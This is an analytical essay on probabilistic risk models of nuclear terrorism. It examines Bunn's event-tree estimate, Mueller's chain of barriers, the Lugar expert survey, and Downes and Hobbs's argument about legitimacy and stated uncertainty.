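# Risk Models in Contested Security Research: Legitimacy, Authority and Stated Uncertainty

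## What is the claim about risk models, and where does it come from?

A risk model is an explicit set of assumptions and calculations used to estimate how likely or how harmful a danger is. Engineers use risk models to study reactor accidents, and insurers use them to price car insurance. Both have records of past failures to work from. Some analysts in security studies build risk models for events that have never happened. Their estimates are much harder to defend, but the models may also serve to get people to take the subject seriously.

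In *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (2017), Downes and Hobbs, both researchers at King's College London, reviewed attempts to calculate the chance of a terrorist nuclear attack and judged the resulting figures misleading. They still praised the model in Matthew Bunn's *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006). They wrote that it "legitimises investigation into this contentious subject", but cautioned that nobody should treat the outputs as "inviolable" and that analysts who use such models should acknowledge this. Bunn, a nuclear policy researcher at Harvard, had split the path to an attack into steps, given each a plausible probability and calculated a 29 percent chance of an attack over ten years.

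The praise and its proviso take up two sentences of a twenty-page article. Most of the rest gives reasons to distrust the numbers, and the praise makes little sense without those reasons.

### Two camps, both with numbers

People have worried about nuclear terrorism since the first atomic bombs were built. In 1946 Robert Oppenheimer told a closed session of Congress that a small group could smuggle an atomic weapon into New York, and that the only defence would be for inspectors to open every crate with a screwdriver. The debate over how likely such an attack is intensified after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *Nuclear terrorism*, a short essay about their article, Downes and Hobbs describe two camps. One holds that terrorists now want mass casualties, that they could get nuclear material without great difficulty, and that the know-how has spread. The other replies that terrorists can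 kill a great many people without a nuclear bomb, that building one is very hard, and that the alarm distracts officials from more pressing matters.

The camps' estimates differed widely. Graham Allison, who wrote a 2004 book on nuclear terrorism, judged an attack more likely than not. Downes and Hobbs read this as an annual chance, though Bunn lists Allison among forecasters for a whole decade. The political scientist John Mueller put the annual chance at about one in three billion. The exchanges became personal. The physicist Peter Zimmerman, whom critics had called alarmist, headed a section of a 2009 paper "John Mueller: Pollyanna?", and Jacques Hymans, a scholar of nuclear proliferation, pointed out that Allison had cited the novelist Tom Clancy as a technical authority. Money was also at stake, since governments were spending billions of dollars on securing nuclear material and wanted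 to know whether the spending worked.

### Frequency and degree of belief

A disagreement of that size doesn't prove that either man made a mistake in his arithmetic. Much depends on what a probability is.

On one reading, probability is a frequency. If you flip a coin many times, the share of heads settles near one half. Insurers reason the same way when they use young male drivers' past accidents to justify charging them higher premiums. The method needs many cases, and its great advantage is that two analysts with the same data and tools should get the same result. It still involves some judgement, because somebody has to decide which past cases count as similar.

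On the other reading, a probability is a person's degree of belief. This is called subjective probability, and people use it for questions that no dataset can answer, such as how likely a particular 12-year-old boy is to grow up to be a scientist, an example Downes and Hobbs borrow from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Each person's numbers must be consistent, so that the chances of all possible outcomes add up to 100 percent, but the mathematics doesn't require two people to agree. Since no terrorist group has ever set off a nuclear weapon, every estimate of the chance of an attack is a subjective probability, even if it involved a lot of arithmetic.

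*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), one of the standard papers on risk analysis, defines a risk by three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Kaplan and Garrick too treat probability as a state of knowledge, but they leave less room for disagreement, because they follow the physicist E. T. Jaynes in holding that two rational people with exactly the same evidence must arrive at the same number. If so, either Allison and Mueller had different evidence or one of them reasoned less well. In practice it is hard to tell which, because no two experts share all their background knowledge.

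### The bureau of standards

A person who states a subjective probability of "0.632" needs a way to show others what the number means. Kaplan and Garrick provide one with a lottery basket. It holds a thousand mixed coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000, and a blindfolded person is about to draw one. "Probability 0.632" is the confidence that person feels that the coupon will be number 632 or lower. When someone later gives a horse the same probability of winning tomorrow's race, listeners know how sure the speaker is, although the race happens only once. Known frequencies thus serve as a "bureau of standards" against which people can compare degrees of confidence.

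Downes and Hobbs borrow the phrase but change what it refers to. In their account, the bureau is an analyst's stock of known frequencies for similar events. The analyst assesses an event that has no data by comparing it with these. The original bureau is never empty, because a lottery basket is always available, but a stock of similar events can be empty or hold only slightly relevant material. The case against putting numbers on nuclear terrorism depends on that possibility.

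Kaplan and Garrick drew the opposite conclusion. When people say they have too little data to use probability, they reply that in such a case "there is nothing else one can do but use probability". A reader of the 2017 article alone would not guess that its key term comes from a defence of the practice it criticises.

I would not conclude that the criticism fails, though.

The lottery basket defines what 0.3 means, but an analyst needs evidence about terrorist groups and uranium to judge whether 0.3 is a sensible figure for a terrorist group's chance of buying stolen uranium. The same 1981 paper gives an example from a more favourable case. It estimates how often a turbine will shut down at one power plant by combining general knowledge of how people build and run turbines with the records of that plant and similar ones. No terrorist attack with a nuclear bomb is on record, and it is far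 from clear what would count as a similar case.

A record with no attacks does carry some information, as Kaplan and Garrick insist. If the chance of an attack had been one in two every year since the 1940s, seventy years without one would be extremely unlikely. At one in a hundred, the odds of no attack would be roughly even, and at one in three billion, a clean record would be almost certain. The record is therefore strong evidence against the highest figure but does very little to distinguish between the other two.

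### The knowledge gap

Downes and Hobbs distinguish two things that make someone good at this work, using terms from a 1968 article by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy in a meteorology journal. "Normative goodness" is skill with probabilities, such as turning a hunch into a probability that is consistent with one's others, and it improves with training. "Substantive goodness" is knowledge of the subject. A statistician who has never studied terrorism may have only normative goodness, and a veteran intelligence officer may have only substantive goodness.

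The paper argues that analysts can't make up for their lack of knowledge about nuclear terrorism by learning more, because there isn't enough to learn. It coins the term "knowledge gap" for the distance between the frequency data that exist and the event an analyst wants to estimate. The gap is a property of the event, so when it is large, every analyst is badly placed to make the estimate, however clever or experienced.

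The example comes from Bunn, who gave a group seeking nuclear material a 30 percent chance of trying the black market and gave such an attempt a 20 percent chance of success. The history behind those figures is largely that of two organisations, al Qaeda and the Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo. Both tried to buy material, and neither is known to have succeeded. Two cases are enough to show that groups do try this route, but too few to tell whether the chance of success is 20 percent or 2 percent.

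The idea is useful but rather imprecise. Downes and Hobbs offer no way to measure the gap and no threshold above which numbers become worthless. They also write that nothing an analyst does can help, which is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that researchers study ordinary black markets to learn how a nuclear one might work. The gap seems to vary by step. Researchers know something about theft and smuggling, but much less about what a group with a bomb would decide to do with it.

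### Virtual risk

The two authors take the general category into which nuclear terrorism falls from John Adams, a British geographer who has written about risk for decades. In *Hard facts and erratic people*, Adams (1997) offered his scheme as a way out of a dispute at the Royal Society, where contributors to a report could not agree whether risk was objectively measurable or a product of culture. He argued that the answer depends on the risk in question.

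Adams (2016), in *Risk and Culture*, sorts risks into three kinds. People perceive some risks directly, such as those of crossing a road or climbing a tree, and manage them by instinct and experience, without calculation. They perceive others only through science. Cholera, for example, takes a microscope to see and training to understand. Other risks are "virtual", which means scientists don't know the answer or can't agree on it. His examples are mad cow disease and its human form, low-level radiation, mobile phones, passive smoking and global warming. He links the scheme to the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, where the odds are known, and uncertainty, where they aren't. Virtual risks are uncertainties in Knight's sense, and in Adams's view people who argue about them fall back on their existing beliefs. Adams (2006), in *Three framing devices for managing risk*,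 warns that mistaking a virtual risk for one on which science has clear advice leads to confusion.

Downes and Hobbs again change the meaning slightly. They define virtual risks by a shortage of data and treat disagreement among experts as the result, and their extreme example is an invasion by hostile aliens. But there is a great deal of data on several items on Adams's list, and most climate scientists would object to its including global warming. Calling a danger "virtual" can therefore be a way of taking sides in the dispute. Nuclear terrorism fits both definitions, since the data are scarce and expert estimates differ by a factor of at least hundreds of millions.

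### What the model was supposed to have done

If an estimate of a virtual risk is only an opinion in numerical form, why praise a model that produces one? Downes and Hobbs reply that prediction is only one use of a model. Writing a model down forces analysts to state their assumptions, and it gives people who disagree something specific to disagree about. Two experts who are far apart on the overall chance of an attack may discover that they differ mainly on whether a group could buy the material, and that becomes a question for research. The authors want groups of experts to do this together, where so far individuals have mostly worked alone. They cite Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Seth Guikema, who filled their own model of terrorist threats with fictitious numbers and said that its value lay in the framework for reasoning. (They also think that Bunn's kind of model handles terrorists badly,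 because terrorists change their plans when defences change and machine parts don't.)

The remark about legitimacy belongs to this part of the argument, and the authors assert it without citing a survey of scholars, a change in funding or an official who took up the subject after reading Bunn. The sentence before it, on the power of breaking an intractable question into smaller ones, quotes an article about the Drake equation, a formula for estimating how many alien civilisations we might be able to contact. That article is odd support for a claim about security research, particularly because the authors themselves use an alien invasion as their example of a hopeless case for quantification.

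They also don't show that the subject lacked legitimacy beforehand, which is different from being contentious. By the time Bunn's article appeared, Allison's book was in print and Senator Richard Lugar had polled security experts on the chance of a nuclear attack. People were arguing over the answer, which suggests they thought the question deserved their attention.

### Legitimacy and authority

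Legitimacy and authority are easy to confuse. A research area has legitimacy when scholars, funders or officials accept that it deserves serious study, whatever the answer turns out to be. A model's output has authority to the extent that people act on it without examining the assumptions behind it. Suppose a neighbour looks up at an old roof and says there is a one-in-three chance that it will leak this winter. That is a good enough reason to inspect the roof, but a poor reason to pay for a new one, and a worse reason to set aside exactly a third of the cost.

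Given that distinction, the 2017 passage and the argument around it contain three claims, each of which could be true without the others.

- Modelling a disputed danger helps to win the subject a hearing.
- People then trust the model's outputs more than they should.
- Stating the model's limits prevents this.

Downes and Hobbs offer a little more on excessive trust than on legitimacy. They note that estimates of nuclear terrorism appear in both government testimony and the academic literature, and complain that most studies "over-reached and under-caveated their conclusions". But a figure can appear in testimony without changing anyone's mind, and they don't trace any decision back to an estimate.

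The proviso relies on the claim about stated limits, and Bunn's article is an awkward test of that claim. Bunn did what the proviso asks of an analyst, eleven years before anyone wrote it. His opening paragraph warns that nobody can reliably calculate the size of the risk. He adds that a different model structure would probably change the answer more than different inputs would, and that he has not tried to assess by how much. He invites readers who dislike his numbers to put in their own. But the proviso also depends on readers seeing these limits, and many may encounter the 29 percent in a speech or a newspaper and never see the article.

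Winning a hearing may also conflict with stating a model's limits. If officials listen because a precise figure looks scientific, a caveat strong enough to undermine the figure's authority may also make them stop listening to the subject. If they listen because someone has broken a frightening question into parts they can examine, an analyst could publish the parts without the total and still keep their attention. Downes and Hobbs praise the model for breaking the question into parts, but elsewhere in the same article they say it is the numbers that appeal to the public and policy-makers.

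## How does a model turn an unprecedented attack into a number?

Bunn broke the question into parts with an event tree, which engineers use to study nuclear reactor accidents. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches wherever more than one thing can happen next. Suppose that when a reactor loses its cooling water, the backup pump fails to start one time in a hundred, and the operator overlooks a failed pump one time in ten. Multiplying these probabilities gives a one-in-a-thousand chance that the pump fails and the operator doesn't notice.

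The operator's figure has to be a conditional probability, the chance of a mistake given that the pump has already failed. If the power cut that stopped the pump also put out the control room lights, the operator may miss the failure half the time, and the combined probability rises to one in two hundred. An analyst who used the operator's error rate from an ordinary day would get a number five times too low.

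When analysts apply the method to terrorism, the branches stand for what people decide and attempt. The arithmetic stays just as simple, which Downes and Hobbs see as one reason the method is popular.

### From two groups to 29 percent

Bunn starts with two terrorist groups that want a nuclear weapon and have some chance of getting one. Each has a 30 percent chance per year of seriously trying to acquire a weapon or the material for one, so together they average 0.6 attempts a year. Each attempt follows one of four routes.

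| Route | Chance that a group picks it | Chance that it works | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft with an insider's help | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Purchase on the black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Supply by a state | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The routes are alternatives, so their products add, and they come to 0.20. One attempt in five gets the group what it was after. The group must then produce a working bomb, which Bunn gives a probability of 0.4, and deliver and detonate it, which he gives 0.7. Those steps follow one another, so he multiplies:

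0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056

An attempt therefore has a 5.6 percent chance of ending in an attack. (The printed equation has 0.5 for the state route's chance of success, a misprint for the 0.05 in Bunn's list of inputs. With 0.5 the result would be 8.1 percent.)

To get from attempts to years, Bunn works out the chance that every attempt fails and subtracts it from one. A single attempt fails with probability 0.944. With 0.6 attempts a year, the chance of an attack in any one year is

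1 − 0.944^0.6 = 0.034

and over ten years it is

1 − (1 − 0.034)^10 = 0.29

So 3.4 percent a year and 29 percent a decade are the same estimate. Adding up ten years at 3.4 percent would give 34 percent, which is too high because it counts a decade with two attacks twice. The exponent of 0.6 is a shortcut, since attempts come in whole numbers, but it barely changes the result. If each group either tries or doesn't try in a given year, the ten-year figure is 28.7 percent.

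Bunn then multiplies the 29 percent by $4 trillion, his figure for the destruction and some of the economic and political damage that would follow. This gives an expected loss of $1.17 trillion per decade.

The same inputs have now produced figures per attempt, per year and per decade. Writers on nuclear terrorism have confused such units more than once, and Bunn himself seems to have done so.

### Where the inputs come from

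Bunn offers his values as "one plausible estimate", and the evidence behind them is uneven.

He thinks one or two groups, al Qaeda and perhaps some Chechen militants, were both capable and interested in 2006. He also sees a reasonably strong case that there were none before the late 1980s. If he is right, the attack-free decades before then are very weak evidence of how hard the task is, because nobody capable was trying. The relevant record began when al Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo took shape, so it is much shorter than the seventy-odd years since the first atomic bombs.

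To estimate the yearly chance of an attempt per group, Bunn counts three to six known attempts by two groups in fifteen years. That is thirty group-years, so the known cases support a figure of 10 to 20 percent. Bunn uses 30 percent because some attempts may have gone undetected. That is possible, but it puts an input with a large effect on the result above the range the known cases support.

Bunn's choice of routes is a little odd. He knows of no confirmed case in which terrorists attacked a nuclear site clearly intending to steal weapons or material. Insiders have stolen material, but apparently never at the prompting of terrorists. He concludes that a group is unlikely to choose either kind of theft, yet in his example the two kinds make up half of all attempts. This matters less than one would expect, because the ten-year figure would only fall to 25 percent if every would-be thief became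 a black-market buyer instead.

States had confirmed eighteen seizures of stolen weapons-usable material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and none of the known cases seems to have involved a real buyer. Bunn concedes that a 20 percent chance of success on the black market may therefore look high, though he points out that competent thieves with real customers may be the ones who never get caught. He gives a 20 percent share to the route of getting a bomb from a government, which he concedes may also be too high because nobody has evidence that a terrorist group ever asked for one. He puts that route's chance of success at only 5 percent because a government would be handing its most powerful weapon to people it couldn't control, and would risk devastating retaliation if anyone traced the weapon back.

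The two remaining inputs, 0.4 for producing a working bomb and 0.7 for using it, have the least support. Bunn cites a 1977 US government study that judged a small group might be able to build a crude weapon, but "might be able to" is consistent with many probabilities, including both 0.4 and 0.04.

### Changing one input

The known cases support a 10 to 20 percent chance that each group makes an attempt in a given year. With Bunn's other inputs unchanged, using 10 percent lowers the chance of an attack over ten years from 29 to 11 percent, and using 20 percent lowers it to 21 percent.

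Other inputs matter much more or much less. A tenfold cut in the success rate of black-market purchases lowers the ten-year figure only from 29 to 22 percent, because the other three routes stay open. The same cut in the chance of producing a working bomb lowers it to 3.3 percent, because every route includes that step. Breaking the question into parts is useful because it lets a researcher see which uncertain input affects the result most. Here that input is the chance of producing a working bomb, which is also one of the inputs with the least evidence.

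Bunn uses the model mainly to compare policies. In one example, better security at nuclear sites halves the success rate of both kinds of theft, cuts the success rate of black-market purchases by 40 percent and reduces each group's attempts by a fifth. Together, these changes lower the ten-year risk to 14 percent. In another example, counterterrorism removes a fifth of the groups and lowers the remaining groups' chance of success by 40 percent, and Bunn reports that the risk falls to 9.4 percent.

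The second calculation looks wrong. Bunn appears to have applied the 40 percent cut to 0.034, the chance of an attack per year, when his formula uses 0.056, the chance per attempt. With 0.056 the answer is about 15 percent. Counterterrorism does much better than site security in the printed figures, but this correction makes the two roughly equal. Bunn recommends doing both, so his advice still holds, but the printed figures would have misled a reader who used them to divide a budget.

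Bunn admits that his calculation is rough. He treats all groups as alike, allows each at most one serious attempt a year and assumes that no fifth route exists. Modellers normally give each input a range, draw values at random many thousands of times and report how widely the answers vary. Bunn only tries out a few changes, because he has no idea what shape the ranges should take.

The layout of the tree matters too. Bunn describes earlier models in which every site with bomb material carried a fixed chance of theft, or in which risk rose in proportion to the amount of material. In his model a few groups make a few attempts, so a site with enough material for a thousand bombs is hardly more dangerous than a site with enough for ten. Under the proportional rule it would be a hundred times more dangerous. An official choosing which sites to secure would get quite different advice from the two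 models, and no adjustment to the probabilities inside either one would reveal that. (How much allowance to make for the chance that a model is itself wrong is a question about stating its limits.)

### Twenty barriers

John Mueller also multiplied the probabilities of individual steps, but reached a far smaller number. Reason's *Who's Still Afraid of Osama?* quotes his conclusion in a University of Chicago presentation that the likelihood of a terrorist group coming up with an atomic bomb "seems to be vanishingly small". In *How Likely Is Nuclear Terrorism?*, Kocher explains that the analyst using this kind of model lists everything a group would have to do, from getting a weapon to setting it off, gives each step a probability of success and combines the probabilities. Many of the steps are fairly ordinary activities, such as smuggling, and people know a fair amount about them.

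In *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*, Allison (2009) says Mueller lists twenty steps and quotes him as putting the group's chance of success at "worse than one in a million". Downes and Hobbs give his figure as one in three billion. Multiplying twenty equal probabilities can produce roughly either number. A one-in-two chance at each step gives an overall chance of one in 2^20, or about one in 1.05 million, while a one-in-three chance gives one in 3^20, or about one in 3.5 billion.

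Nobody could tell from the evidence whether a typical barrier stops half of all groups or two-thirds of them, yet the choice changes the answer by a factor of more than 3,000. A long chain of steps magnifies any small disagreement about the chance of success at each one. If that chance were 90 percent, the group would succeed 12 percent of the time. Bunn's 5.6 percent per attempt is equivalent to twenty steps with an 87 percent chance of success at each, so one can also describe his dispute with Mueller as a disagreement over whether the average barrier lets through 87 percent of groups or between a third and a half.

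Using the same probability for every barrier also ignores what a group's earlier successes imply about its later chances. The chance of passing the fifteenth barrier should be the chance for a group that has already passed fourteen, and such a group is probably well organised, well funded and lucky. Suppose that only one group in a thousand has a 90% chance of passing each barrier, and that the rest have no chance. A group picked at random would then succeed about one time in 8,000, which is still unlikely but more than 400,000 times as likely as one in 3.5 billion.

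Allison objects to the list itself. He says some of the steps are unnecessary, such as placing a technically skilled team in the target country beforehand. He says others must be complete before an attempt to acquire material can begin, so their probability should be 100 percent. He also says Mueller assumes somebody would notice a theft, although nobody had reported the material missing in any of eighteen documented seizures.

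The objection about preparatory steps holds only if an attempt starts when a group goes after the material, as in Bunn's model. In that case, Allison is right to remove those steps. If an attempt instead starts when a few people first decide they want a bomb, the steps belong in the chain, since most such people will presumably never get as far as looking for material. Either definition can be used, but a success rate based on one can't be combined with a count of attempts based on the other.

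I doubt that a better list would settle the matter. Kocher complains that no data exist to test Mueller's model or Allison's view, so a reader cannot tell which is closer to the truth.

### What each figure is a probability of

Mueller's figure is the chance that a single attempt succeeds at every step in a chain. Converting it to an annual probability requires an estimate of how many attempts will be made each year, which the chain doesn't include. Downes and Hobbs nevertheless describe the figure as annual.

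They do the same with Allison's forecast. His 2009 article restates the judgement from his book that, if governments do no more and no less than they are doing, the odds of terrorists devastating one of the world's great cities with a nuclear weapon within a decade are greater than 50 percent. If the risk is the same every year, 50 percent over a decade is 6.7 percent a year. Allison's forecast is also conditional on policy staying the same, and governments went on to spend billions of dollars on nuclear security, so a decade without such an attack wouldn't prove him wrong.

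Allison's forecast is easy to confuse with others that use similar words. He cites a congressional commission that judged a terrorist attack somewhere in the world by the end of 2013 "more likely than not", but the commission was counting attacks with any weapon of mass destruction, including chemical and biological ones. He also cites the physicist Richard Garwin, who told Congress in 2007 that he put the chance of a nuclear explosion at 20 percent a year. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on weapons policy, quoted Garwin's testimony and calculated that 20 percent a year compounds to nearly 90 percent over ten years. The blogger thought this was too high and would have put the probability about ten times lower.

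The other widely circulated number comes from *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005). Lugar sent questions to 132 experts whose opinions he valued and received 85 replies. One question was about the chance of "an attack involving a nuclear explosion occurring somewhere in the world" within ten years. The 79 answers to it ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The median was 20 percent, but a minority of very high answers pulled the average up to 29.2 percent.

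Lugar's question covered attacks by governments as well as by terrorists. He asked separately which was more likely to be responsible, and 79 percent of respondents chose terrorists. That figure is a share of people, and it would include anyone who thought terrorists only slightly more likely as well as anyone who was sure. Multiplying 29.2 by 0.79 therefore doesn't give a probability for terrorism alone.

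The survey average matches Bunn's 29 percent. Bunn rightly attributed this to chance, since the two figures describe different events. Three years later, Allison presented them as "identical" in a passage listing authorities against Mueller. Bunn had chosen his inputs as an illustration, so the agreement doesn't confirm his estimate. Allison was also one of Lugar's 85 respondents, so the survey isn't entirely independent support for his side.

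Lugar warned that he had not meant to conduct "a scientific poll". Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, looked at nearly two decades of documents citing the survey and found that most took its results at face value. In the appendix to that study, Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) include a paper from 2005, the year of the survey, that reported the 29.2 percent as the chance of an attack on the United States, although Lugar had asked about an attack anywhere in the world.

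The table gives each figure in its proper unit, and the last column converts them all to a ten-year period. Converting Mueller's figure requires a number of attempts, so the table uses Bunn's six per decade.

| Whose figure | Figure as given | Probability of what | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garwin | 20 percent | A nuclear explosion within one year | 89 percent, if every year is alike |
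| Allison | More than 50 percent | Terrorists devastating a great city within ten years, if policy stays the same | More than 50 percent |
| Bunn | 29 percent | A terrorist nuclear attack anywhere within ten years | 29 percent |
| Lugar's respondents | Average 29.2 percent, median 20 percent | A nuclear attack by anyone, anywhere, within ten years | Average 29.2 percent, median 20 percent |
| Mueller, at one in two per step | About one in a million | One attempt succeeding | About one in 175,000 |
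| Mueller, at one in three per step | About one in 3.5 billion | One attempt succeeding | About one in 580 million |

Booker and colleagues note that none of the attacks in the survey had happened by the time they wrote. But at Bunn's rate, the chance of two decades in a row without an attack is about one in two, so the absence of attacks hardly counts against his estimate. If the risk of an attack were 50 percent a decade, the chance would be one in four.

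### The nine orders of magnitude

Downes and Hobbs say that expert estimates differ by up to nine orders of magnitude, a factor of a billion. They compare one in two with Mueller's one in three billion. But they also print Mueller's figure as 0.0000000003 percent, when one in three billion is 0.00000003 percent, a hundred times larger. They seem to have written the probability as a decimal and then added a percent sign. Taken literally, the essay's figures are more than eleven orders of magnitude apart rather than nine.

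With the units corrected, the gap between Allison's figure and one in 580 million is a factor of about 290 million, or eight and a half orders of magnitude. This is close to the published claim only by luck, because the correction could have moved the result far in either direction. If each of Mueller's steps has a one-in-two chance, the gap shrinks to a factor of about 87,000, or roughly five orders. So more than three of the nine orders in the published claim come from choosing between two round fractions that nobody measured.

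Nearly all the rest of the range comes from Mueller's end. In 2006, Bunn found that informed observers put the chance of an attack on a major city within a decade at between 1 and 50 percent. Those estimates differ by a factor of fifty, as one would expect from people with little data and different temperaments. Most experts' estimates are fairly close together, and the range reaches nine orders of magnitude because one calculation with a very long chain is far from the others.

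That doesn't make the calculation wrong. The forecasters near the top may have influenced one another. Lugar chose people who worked on preventing such attacks, and none of them thought their own country was spending too much on prevention.

Allison argues that the difference between a 1 percent and a 20 percent chance is "relatively insignificant", given how terrible an attack would be. Bunn's figures partly support this. With a loss of $4 trillion, even a 1 percent chance over ten years gives an expected loss of $40 billion, enough to justify a large programme. Officials can therefore ignore the disagreement among the forecasters with the highest estimates. But at one in 580 million the expected loss is about $7,000 a decade, too little to justify such a programme, so they can't ignore Mueller on the same grounds. They need a reason to think his chain is wrong, and the best one available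 is probably that its steps depend on one another.

### An opponent who chooses

So far the analyst has held the probabilities fixed while comparing policies, but terrorists adapt to new defences. Downes and Hobbs note that after airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but terrorists took more hostages and attempted more assassinations, with a similar loss of civilian life. An analyst who counted only hijackings would have called the policy a success.

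Bunn's model can show the effect. Suppose new security measures cut the success rate of theft with an insider's help from 30 to 15 percent. If groups keep choosing their routes in the same proportions, the ten-year risk falls from 29 to 23 percent. But if the groups that would have recruited an insider switch to a route that works 20 percent of the time, the risk falls only to 25 percent, and about a third of the expected benefit is gone.

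Downes and Hobbs's deeper complaint is that to estimate how likely a group is to try the black market, an expert must already have a view of what the group wants, what it can afford and how it rates its chances elsewhere. That amounts to understanding the group's whole strategy, which was supposed to be the model's output. They borrow the point from a National Research Council committee that reviewed the US government's bioterrorism assessment in 2008 and held that the probabilities of an adversary's choices "should be the outputs of analysis, not required input parameters".

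The same difficulty affects a formula that terrorism analysts often use, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the chance that someone attacks a target, vulnerability is the chance that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the damage. Louis Anthony Cox criticised the formula in a 2008 paper, *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks*. Multiplying the three is safe only when they are independent, and an attacker who can pick the weakest target makes threat depend on vulnerability.

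A burglar is choosing between two shops with equally valuable stock. A break-in would succeed 80 percent of the time at the first shop and 20 percent of the time at the second. A burglar who knows this will choose the first shop, so the true chance of a successful burglary is 80 percent, and a lock that made the second shop impregnable wouldn't change it. An analyst who doesn't know the burglar's plans gives each shop an even chance of being the target and puts the overall chance of a successful burglary at 50 percent. By that estimate the lock would lower the chance to 40 percent, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that it was worth buying.

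Bunn acknowledges that terrorists will presumably choose the method they think most likely to work, and that they may respond to better security by recruiting more people and buying better weapons. His site-security example includes one reaction, a one-fifth fall in the number of attempts, but he assumes this figure rather than calculating it, and it favours the defender. He describes the reactions that would favour the attacker but leaves them out of the model.

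This problem may matter little for a rough estimate of the overall danger, since shifting groups between routes changes the total by a few percentage points. But Bunn recommends using the model to compare policies, and there the opponent's response can determine which policy looks better.

### Models that let the opponent respond

Downes and Hobbs suggest replacing the fixed chain with a model that moves between states. A group might be uninterested in nuclear weapons, looking for material, or in possession of some. Each year it has a certain probability of moving from one state to another, and a change of policy changes those probabilities. The group can also give up, start again or fall back a stage, which a one-way chain doesn't allow. If the model includes someone choosing between policies, it is called a Markov decision process. Downes and Hobbs say that only a small number of speculative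 studies had tried this kind of approach in the field.

This is more realistic, but it doesn't fully answer their own objection. Someone still has to estimate how likely the group is to change its plans under each policy, so the group's choices remain inputs, and there are now more of them. To make these choices outputs, the analyst has to specify what the group wants and knows, then calculate how it would respond to each defence. This is simple in the burglar's case, because the burglar wants money and knows both shops.

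It is much harder for a terrorist group. Aum Shinrikyo was based largely in a rich country with a functioning police force. Al Qaeda worked across borders, sometimes in states with hardly any security forces and sometimes with direct help from a government. A plan that made sense to one might have seemed absurd to the other. Downes and Hobbs criticise existing models for treating such groups as interchangeable.

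They also suggest a less ambitious approach, keeping the event tree as a list of decisions and studying each one with whatever method fits. For example, research on ordinary black markets could inform the branch on buying material. They also object that earlier group efforts, including Lugar's, mostly collected overall probabilities. If a respondent wrote "20 percent" in 2005, readers can't tell whether the theft, the bomb or the will to use it seemed unlikely to that person.

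## Do models make a disputed danger a legitimate subject?

An event tree can change how people discuss a danger, even if nobody believes its numbers, because it breaks the danger into smaller questions. Most people can only guess whether terrorists will ever set off a nuclear bomb, but they can look for evidence on whether a guard at a research reactor would take a bribe. A scholar who dismisses the large question as guesswork may accept the smaller one as ordinary research.

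### How a model could win a hearing

Bunn separated the four routes to nuclear material in his model because each calls for a different policy. Police stings, for example, may frighten people who sell stolen uranium, but they won't stop a government from handing over a bomb. The threat of retaliation might stop it. Officials can use the model to see how large the danger might be and what they could do about it.

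A model can also give opponents shared terms. In 2001 President George W. Bush called rogue states "clearly the most likely sources" of nuclear weapons for terrorists, and Bunn describes that belief as fundamental to the case for invading Iraq. In Bunn's example, supply by states accounts for only a twentieth of the risk, so eliminating it would lower the ten-year risk from 29 to 28 percent. With the other inputs unchanged, states would account for most of the risk only if more than 95 percent of terrorists' approaches to governments succeeded. Someone who agreed with Bush could reply that terrorists would approach governments far more often than Bunn assumed, or that guards would stop more thieves, and researchers can investigate either claim.

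The model may also help an official who has to justify a decision to people who don't trust the official's judgement.

### Officials who need a defence

The historian Theodore Porter made this argument about numbers in general in *Trust in Numbers* (1995). Unelected officials can be accused of acting on bias or whim. If they decide by a calculation or a fixed rule, the decision has "at least the appearance of being fair and impersonal", and the numbers substitute for personal trust in the officials.

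The numbers can still be biased. Porter describes how two rival US agencies, the Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation, each produced cost-benefit analyses that favoured its own interests. People with more secure standing often resist fixed rules. Actuaries in Victorian England fought government attempts to impose standard methods, to protect their professional judgement. High-energy physicists, who work in a close community, rely heavily on personal knowledge of one another.

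Downes and Hobbs cite Porter to explain why numerical models appeal to the public and policy-makers. His argument gives less support to their remark about legitimacy, because an official may have to defend a decision long after everyone has accepted that the subject is serious. For example, a transport department might use accident statistics to choose which junction to rebuild, not to persuade people that crashes matter.

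Porter also holds that outside pressure pushes officials to use numbers. If he is right, a model may appear because people are already demanding action on a danger, so it matters a great deal whether the model or the demand came first.

### Nuclear terrorism before and after the model

Downes and Hobbs call Bunn's model "highly influential" and say that numerical estimates influence nuclear security decisions at the highest levels. The evidence in their footnote for the second claim is weak because it consists of three press articles: one by the forecaster Nate Silver, one by Allison, and a *Time* story about President Barack Obama's worry over a nuclear attack on Manhattan.

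Most of the people who took up the model were already in the field, and none of those named here needed a model to persuade them that nuclear terrorism deserved attention. BASIC's *The P[b(j)] of Proliferation*, a commentary from a nuclear weapons policy think tank, warned readers that they might need their old algebra books and then set out Bunn's inputs. Others who used or criticised the 29 percent figure included Allison, and Downes and Hobbs.

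Bunn testified to a Senate committee in April 2008. His testimony, *The Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2008), began with a break-in five months earlier at Pelindaba, a South African site that stored hundreds of kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. Four armed men got through the fence without setting off an alarm, shot a worker and spent 45 minutes inside before leaving the way they had come. Bunn then asked whether terrorists want nuclear weapons, and whether they could build a bomb, get the material for it and deliver it to a city.

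Those questions closely match the steps of his event tree, but he answered each with "yes" and gave no probabilities. On the difficulty of building a bomb, he cited another article from the journal issue that contained his model. He had a dramatic estimate of his own, but he presented the danger to senators through an incident and some plain questions. Building the model may have helped him organise the testimony. But anyone describing such a plot from beginning to end would ask much the same questions, so the resemblance is only weak evidence that it did.

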